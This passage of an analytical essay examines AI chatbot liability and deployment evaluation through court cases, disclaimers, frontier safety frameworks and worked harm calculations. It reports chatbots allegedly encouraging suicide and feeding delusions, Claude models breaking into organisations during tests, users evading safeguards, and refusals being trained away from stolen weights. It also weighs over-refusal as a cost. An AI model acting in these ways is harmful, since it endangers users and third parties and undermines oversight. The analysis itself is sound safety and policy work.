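The kinds of use in OpenAI's list differ in legal weight. OpenAI's terms may show that the use was unauthorised and unintended, but not that it was unforeseeable. A ban on asking about suicide suggests the use was foreseeable, since a company has little reason to ban something it doesn't expect anyone to do. The terms may also be weak as a contract, because California law lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most of their contracts.

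The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that it warned Raine and that other causes contributed to his death. But they also suggest that the product repeatedly detected the danger, which makes the use harder to call unforeseeable. The outcome may then depend on whether a reasonable change, such as ending these conversations or alerting a parent, would have prevented his death, and on how much of the fault was his. OpenAI has announced parental controls and alerts since the lawsuit. Under a 1974 ruling by California's highest court, juries can consider such later changes as evidence in strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness.

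No court seems to have decided any of this. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined expected OpenAI to use the same defences in every case, so one ruling on misuse could affect many families. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more private suits were expected to join. There doesn't seem to be a public trial date.

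### Rulings in similar cases

The most relevant ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The company had argued that software can't be a product under product liability law, but the judge rejected that as a general rule, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's finding that releasing the app "created a foreseeable risk of harm", and that its makers owed a duty to reduce it.

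This supports the Raine family's approach but doesn't decide the dispute over misuse. At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could test them. She also treated the app as a product only when the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app itself. A reply that encourages a suicidal teenager is harder to classify because it consists of words but also results from how the company trained the model.

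Terms of use are an even weaker defence when the victim never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. She had broken no instruction, and a case was brought in state court for her estate. Courthouse News reported that in the spring of 2026 a federal judge allowed a related claim by Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside that case, but did not rule on misuse.

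A maker's duty may not extend to deliberate crimes. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is strong against a duty to warn, which would require knowing something about the gunman in particular, but weaker against a claim that the design was unsafe. A developer can't tell which user will plan a shooting, but it can expect that some will ask for help with violence, and it can decide how the model should respond.

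### How a disclaimer affects regulation

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers intent mainly from the company's claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how it is sold. Suppose two companies build products on the same language model. One sells an app that "tells you whether a mole is cancerous" and would normally need FDA authorisation first. The other sells a general chatbot "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and can probably release it without FDA review, even if far more people ask the chatbot about their moles than use the app.

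Congress also exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. A company can therefore avoid review by presenting its product as a tool for doctors, or as a source of general information only.

Regulating products by their stated use rewards developers for describing them narrowly and leaving actual use unmeasured. A developer that offered medical advice might have to show that patients can use its product safely. One that disclaims medical advice faces no such requirement, even though its users may be less careful because nobody designed the product for them. There are good reasons not to regulate every product that people might use medically, since that would make search engines medical devices. But when a company knows that a large share of its users ask for something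 it disclaims, the disclaimer is a poor guide to the risk.

Liability reduces this incentive somewhat, because a court can consider foreseeable use regardless of the disclaimer. For example, the parents of the woman with epilepsy who tapered off her medication allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. But a lawsuit like this comes only after someone has died, whereas a device regulator can ask for evidence before the product goes on sale.

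Developers can also be sued for saying their products are safe. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and safeguards that users can easily get around. If the states succeed, a developer that claims its product is safe when people follow the rules may need evidence that the rules work.

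### Blame and prediction

A user can be at fault for a harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented. Fault matters for deciding who pays, but it doesn't change how many people will be hurt. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is worth taking if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is its cost, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of the loss. $P$ is a prediction about actual use, and careless people count in it as much as careful ones.

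In an invented example, a million people a year ask a chatbot about stopping a prescription medicine, and it tells all of them to call a doctor first. Two percent, or 20,000 people, ignore this, and 1 in 1,000 of them is seriously injured, which makes 20 injuries a year. A new design that refuses to write tapering schedules and offers to call a pharmacist would prevent 10 of those injuries. If each injury costs $5 million, the change is worth up to $50 million a year.

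All 20 people ignored an instruction. Suppose juries put 60% of the blame on them, so that the company pays $2 million per injury. The company would then owe $20 million for the 10 injuries that the new design would have prevented. If the design change costs $30 million, a company that considered only its legal bill would reject it, even though the change would prevent $50 million of harm. A fair division of blame can therefore be a poor guide to whether the design should change, so a safety evaluation should report all 10 preventable injuries and leave the division of blame to the court.

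### Does this make developers insurers?

Developers worry that they will be held liable for everything their users do. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers in such cases could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". He also thinks early victories like *Garcia* might give plaintiffs false hope.

The usual reply is that an insurer pays for a loss even when nobody was at fault, whereas a maker normally pays only if its design or warnings were defective and the defect caused the harm. Even then, a careless user may recover less. The EU takes a similar approach. Its new product liability directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use but allows them to reduce damages when the injured person was also at fault.

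That reply works better for cars than for chatbots. When hundreds of millions of people use a product for every purpose, almost any misuse is foreseeable, so foreseeability alone hardly limits a developer's duty. Most of the limit has to come from whether a better design was available and what other users would have lost with it. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all might prevent some deaths, but it would also turn away people who have nobody else to talk to. Courts will need evidence about both groups, mostly from actual use.

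Developers hold most of that evidence, and the law gives them reasons both to collect it and to avoid collecting it. A company that measures how often people ignore its warnings creates a record that plaintiffs can use against it. Not measuring isn't a full defence, because American courts also consider what a maker should have known, but that is harder to prove than what a company wrote in a report. Once the EU's monitoring duty takes effect, it would give providers of high-risk systems much less choice about whether to collect this evidence. The duty would mostly not cover general chatbots whose providers exclude high-risk uses.

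## Which measure should decide whether to deploy?

A developer with a finished product can release it, redesign it, restrict who gets it or add a warning. Tests of intended use, actual use and worst-case use can support different choices, and there is a serious case for basing the decision on any one of them.

### The case for each measure

The case for measuring intended use is that it tests what the developer controls. A developer decides what the model can do, how the interface looks and what the instructions say, but can't make anyone read the instructions. The result of an intended-use test doesn't get worse just because less careful people sign up. The test also shows whether the instructions are good, and its result is the most useful one for someone who plans to follow them.

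Hardly anyone seems to argue that intended use alone should decide whether to release an AI system. The closest position comes from medicine. Hernán and colleagues write that doctors, patients and regulators are often interested in the per-protocol effect, and that a regulator's ideal evidence would come from a trial in which everyone took only the product in question throughout. But Hernán and colleagues prefer a realistic treatment plan to this ideal. For a symptom chatbot, such a plan would have to work for people who have no doctor to consult.

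Supporters of measuring actual use argue that the consequences of releasing a product depend on what people do with it, so a forecast of those consequences should decide whether to deploy. Schwartz and Waters argue for AI tests along these lines, and the FDA reasoned this way when it approved norgestrel despite poor evidence that women took it as directed. An intention-to-treat analysis also needs far fewer assumptions than a per-protocol estimate. But the forecast becomes less reliable the more the trial differs from the release, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns that this difference is often large for AI.

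The argument for basing the decision on worst-case use is that some harms are too large to learn about from experience. The rate of misuse can also change quickly. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can publish it, so an attack that nobody used in the month before release may be common a month later. Vaccaro and colleagues take this position on misuse, as do the largest developers.

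### Which measure developers' thresholds use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists capability thresholds as a common element. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tries to approximate the most an adversary could get out of it. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Because people keep finding better techniques, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound.

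This is a worst-case measure, but the imagined adversary needn't be an expert. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it would give meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another for well-resourced teams trying to develop new weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and assesses a model's inherent risk before considering safeguards.

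Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically prevent a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must then be confident that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't use the model for severe harm. The last two arguments are predictions about actual use. Anthropic similarly assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends partly on use, since it applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets.

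For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company's model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. That finding and the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. "With the right tools and access", it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

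Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, such as training the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The worst-case result therefore determined how strong the safeguards had to be, and the release depended on a judgement about those safeguards.

Other developers have restricted access instead. Google withheld its most powerful model from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a "trusted access" programme for that model. Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), reported that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures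 could keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them.

Harm from ordinary mistakes mostly falls outside these thresholds. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves the rest to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Suppose a symptom chatbot causes 40 serious injuries per 100,000 consultations, and people consult it 100 million times a year. It would cause 40,000 serious injuries a year, well above the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the injuries would build up gradually, and people also suffer such injuries without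 AI, so OpenAI probably wouldn't track the capability.

OpenAI has other policies for less severe harms. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements, and that framework also covers harmful manipulation. For everyday risks, the company's overview of Astra reports that the model answered challenging requests more safely than its predecessor. Some of those requests came from real traffic, but the overview doesn't estimate how often ordinary users come to harm.

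Thresholds also need a baseline, and *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many don't specify whether people in the baseline have AI. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates like these prevent the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last.

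The safeguards can still weaken over time. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### A worked decision

Since these frameworks set no threshold for ordinary mistakes, a developer needs another way to decide. In an invented example, a symptom chatbot leads to 20 serious harms per 100,000 consultations when people follow its instructions and 300 when they don't. Without the chatbot, the same people would suffer 120. If a share $a$ of consultations follows the instructions, the total harm per 100,000 is

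$$20a + 300(1-a) = 300 - 280a$$

The total equals 120 harms per 100,000 consultations, the same as without the chatbot, when adherence is $a = 180/280$, or about 64%. At 80% adherence the total is 76, so releasing the chatbot prevents 44 harms. At 50% it is 160, so the release causes 40 additional harms.

Suppose a trial finds that people follow the instructions 50% of the time. The developer also learns that 60% of consultations come from people with a regular doctor, who follow the instructions 70% of the time, and 40% come from people without one, who follow them 20% of the time. The table compares the options, assuming a rate of 120 per 100,000 for anyone who can't use the chatbot.

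| Option | Harm per 100,000 consultations |
|---|---|
| Don't release | 120 |
| Release as it is | 160 |
| Add a warning that raises adherence to 55% | 146 |
| Restrict it to people with a regular doctor | 110 |
| Redesign it to halve harm among people who don't follow the instructions | 85 |
| Redesign and restrict | 83 |

The intended-use figure of 20 shows that the chatbot is worth improving. If it had been 130, even perfect adherence would have left people worse off than without the chatbot. Intended-use results can therefore be enough to rule out a release, but not to justify one.

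The decision to release the chatbot as it stands depends on actual use, where there are 160 harms against a baseline of 120. The figure of 300, for people who don't follow the instructions, is useful for deciding what to redesign, because this group accounts for 150 of the 160 harms. Halving their harm would also lower the share of users who must follow the instructions for the chatbot to break even, from 64% to 23%.

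A warning would have to raise adherence from 50% to 64% to break even, and to 77% to do as well as the redesign. Few warnings seem likely to do that. Restricting access helps only if the developer can identify a group that follows the instructions more often, and here it helps only a little.

For misuse, developers can test both what a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tried this on four models that are now out of date. They measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, using questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They also measured how often it complied with realistic dangerous requests. To illustrate the method, they set arbitrary limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance.

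OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 could be safe to offer as an online service if OpenAI kept the weights secure, since someone who stole them could train the refusals away, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. The other two models were under both limits and might have been safe with wider access. These conclusions required both tests, because o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores, and o1's low compliance rate would not have shown why its weights needed more protection.

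### When careful users were safer to begin with

The 64% figure assumes that people who follow the instructions and people who don't start with the same risk, so that someone who switched from one group to the other would go from 300 to 20. The Coronary Drug Project is a good reason to doubt this. The table shows two ways the starting risks could differ, with half the consultations in each group.

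| Harm per 100,000 | Follow the instructions | Don't follow them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 20 | 300 | 160 |
| Without it, case A | 40 | 200 | 120 |
| Without it, case B | 15 | 225 | 120 |

In case A, the chatbot halves the risk for people who follow its instructions and raises it by half for the rest. If following the instructions would also halve the risk for the second group, their harm would fall to 100, not 20. The developer would then need 70% adherence to break even, and perfect adherence would reduce the total only to 60.

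In case B, the chatbot raises everyone's risk by a third, so nothing suggests that the instructions protect anyone. Persuading every user to follow them might leave the total at 160. Yet a developer who compared 20 with 120 would believe that following the instructions prevented five-sixths of the harm.

The developer's measurements are the same in both cases. The comparison of 160 with 120 is also the same, because it relies on assigning people to groups at random and not on why some of them ignored the instructions. This is a strong reason to base the release decision on actual use. But the choice between a warning and a redesign depends on which case is true. To find out, the developer could nudge a random subset of users to follow the instructions, as in the earlier example of a button that calls a nurse.

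### Where the average fails

An average over actual users can give the wrong answer even when every user's starting risk is known. Suppose adherence is 80%, so the chatbot's total is 76. Suppose also that an estimated one consultation in 100 million gives decisive help to someone who then kills 10,000 people. That adds an expected 10 deaths per 100,000 consultations, which raises the total to 86, below 120. If the true frequency is one in 10 million, it adds 100 deaths instead, and the total of 176 is above 120.

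No trial could tell these two frequencies apart, so a decision based on the average would depend on a number that nobody can measure. Developers can at least test whether the model can give such help at all and, if so, whether its safeguards would stop a capable attacker, so those are better questions to ask.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. If people achieve nothing without AI and something with it, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study, however, one success can produce this result, as it would have if only one of Active Site's 153 participants had succeeded and that person had AI. Even if AI made no difference, a single success would fall in the AI group about half the time. An infinite ratio is a good reason to run a larger study,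 but weak evidence by itself.

Averages can also hide a group that does badly. The redesigned chatbot has a total of 85 harms, but among people with no regular doctor the total is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 150, or 124. That is slightly more than the 120 without a chatbot, but the 120 is an average for everyone, and people without a doctor may fare worse than average without the chatbot too. If they would have suffered 150 harms, the redesign helps them, and restricting it to people with a doctor would take that benefit away. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group for each subgroup they worry about.

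AI systems can also harm people who never agreed to the protocol. The organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had no chance to follow any instructions. Neither did the woman whom Stein-Erik Soelberg killed after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. A trial that follows up only the users would miss such victims. But adding them to the same total would let benefits to users cancel out harm to others. A chatbot that prevents 44 harms among users and causes 10 among other people would appear to prevent 34. Some people would accept that trade, as most accept the risk that cars pose to pedestrians. Others would object that the people at risk gain nothing from it. Evaluators can't settle this, so they should report the 10 harms to others separately.

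### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Measure that should decide | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a consumer product whose main risk is ordinary mistakes | Actual use, compared with having no product | Results for vulnerable groups and third parties |
| Releasing a professional tool with enforced supervision | Intended use | Whether supervisors catch deliberate errors |
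| Releasing a model that could help someone cause mass harm | Worst-case use, with and without safeguards | Who will get access |
| Choosing between two versions | Actual use, with users assigned at random | Worst-case tests of both, and a fixed baseline |

The decision to deploy a professional tool can rest on intended use because somebody enforces the protocol. For example, a clinic's software can hold advice until a nurse approves it. But the nurse may approve it without paying attention. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The clinic should occasionally insert a wrong recommendation to see whether nurses reject it, while making sure it never reaches a patient. If they usually don't reject it, their supervision isn't working, and the decision should rest on actual use.

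Adherence may differ between versions of the chatbot. Suppose a new version asks more questions. This cuts harm among people who follow the instructions from 20 to 10, but some users lose patience, and adherence falls from 80% to 60%. Total harm rises from 76 to 126. The new version would do better on a test of intended use, even though releasing it would be worse than having no chatbot.

### Objections to measuring actual use

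Actual use changes after release, so a trial may measure behaviour that no longer exists a year later. The break-even point shows how much change a product can tolerate. The original chatbot starts at 80% adherence and does more good than harm until adherence falls below 64%, so it can tolerate a fall of 16 percentage points. A change of that size is possible. For example, full automatic approval was about twice as common among the most experienced Claude Code users as among new ones. A developer could therefore keep measuring adherence after a staged release, and decide in advance to redesign or withdraw the product if adherence falls to 70%. Test results for intended use stay the same when users' behaviour changes because those tests don't measure it.

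A second worry is that counting harm rewards developers for making products less useful. A chatbot that refuses every medical question can't give bad medical advice. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer counts. Suppose the redesigned chatbot, with its total of 85, starts refusing half of all consultations at random. Harm in the logs falls to 42.5. But the people it turns away go back to the rate of harm that gave a total of 120, so they add 60 and the real total rises to 102.5. A randomised trial would count the harm to them, because they stay in the group researchers assigned them to.

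That reply covers only harm, but a cautious chatbot can also waste people's time or withhold information they have a right to. Evaluators should also report unnecessary refusals. OpenAI did this for Astra, reporting fewer refusals of harmless requests along with safer handling of unsafe ones.

Some people object that judging a product by its careless users treats adults as incapable. If someone understands a warning and takes the risk anyway, the developer arguably shouldn't have to prevent the result. This is a good argument when only the user is at risk. An actual-use figure can't distinguish people who chose to ignore a warning from people who didn't notice it, though researchers can ask participants which they did. But many people depart from the intended use without choosing to. Patients often leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters, as happened in Bean and colleagues'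 study.

Measuring actual use also doesn't require restricting adults. In the worked example, the redesign prevented more harm than the restriction and left everyone free to use the chatbot. Publishing separate figures for intended and actual use, as researchers do for contraceptives, would also let people judge the risk for themselves.

The last objection is that trials with real users are slow and expensive, especially for a company that releases several models a year. But guessing can be much worse. If people consult the chatbot 10 million times a year, releasing it causes 4,000 serious harms if adherence is 50%, and holding it back fails to prevent 4,400 if adherence is 80%. Large developers already spend heavily to guard against severe risks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them.

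Researchers can also learn more from each trial by testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Comparing people with and without the AI estimates the effect of access, and comparing the AI alone to people with the AI shows how much performance is lost when people use it. For minor updates, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical model based on earlier trials to predict the effect on users from benchmark scores. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looks worrying.

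That shortcut needs testing before anyone relies on it, because benchmark scores predicted users' results poorly in Bean and colleagues' study. Cost is a better excuse for a small firm with a few thousand customers. Such a firm could start by watching 15 people from each group of users, as medical device makers do, and fix the common mistakes before paying for a trial.
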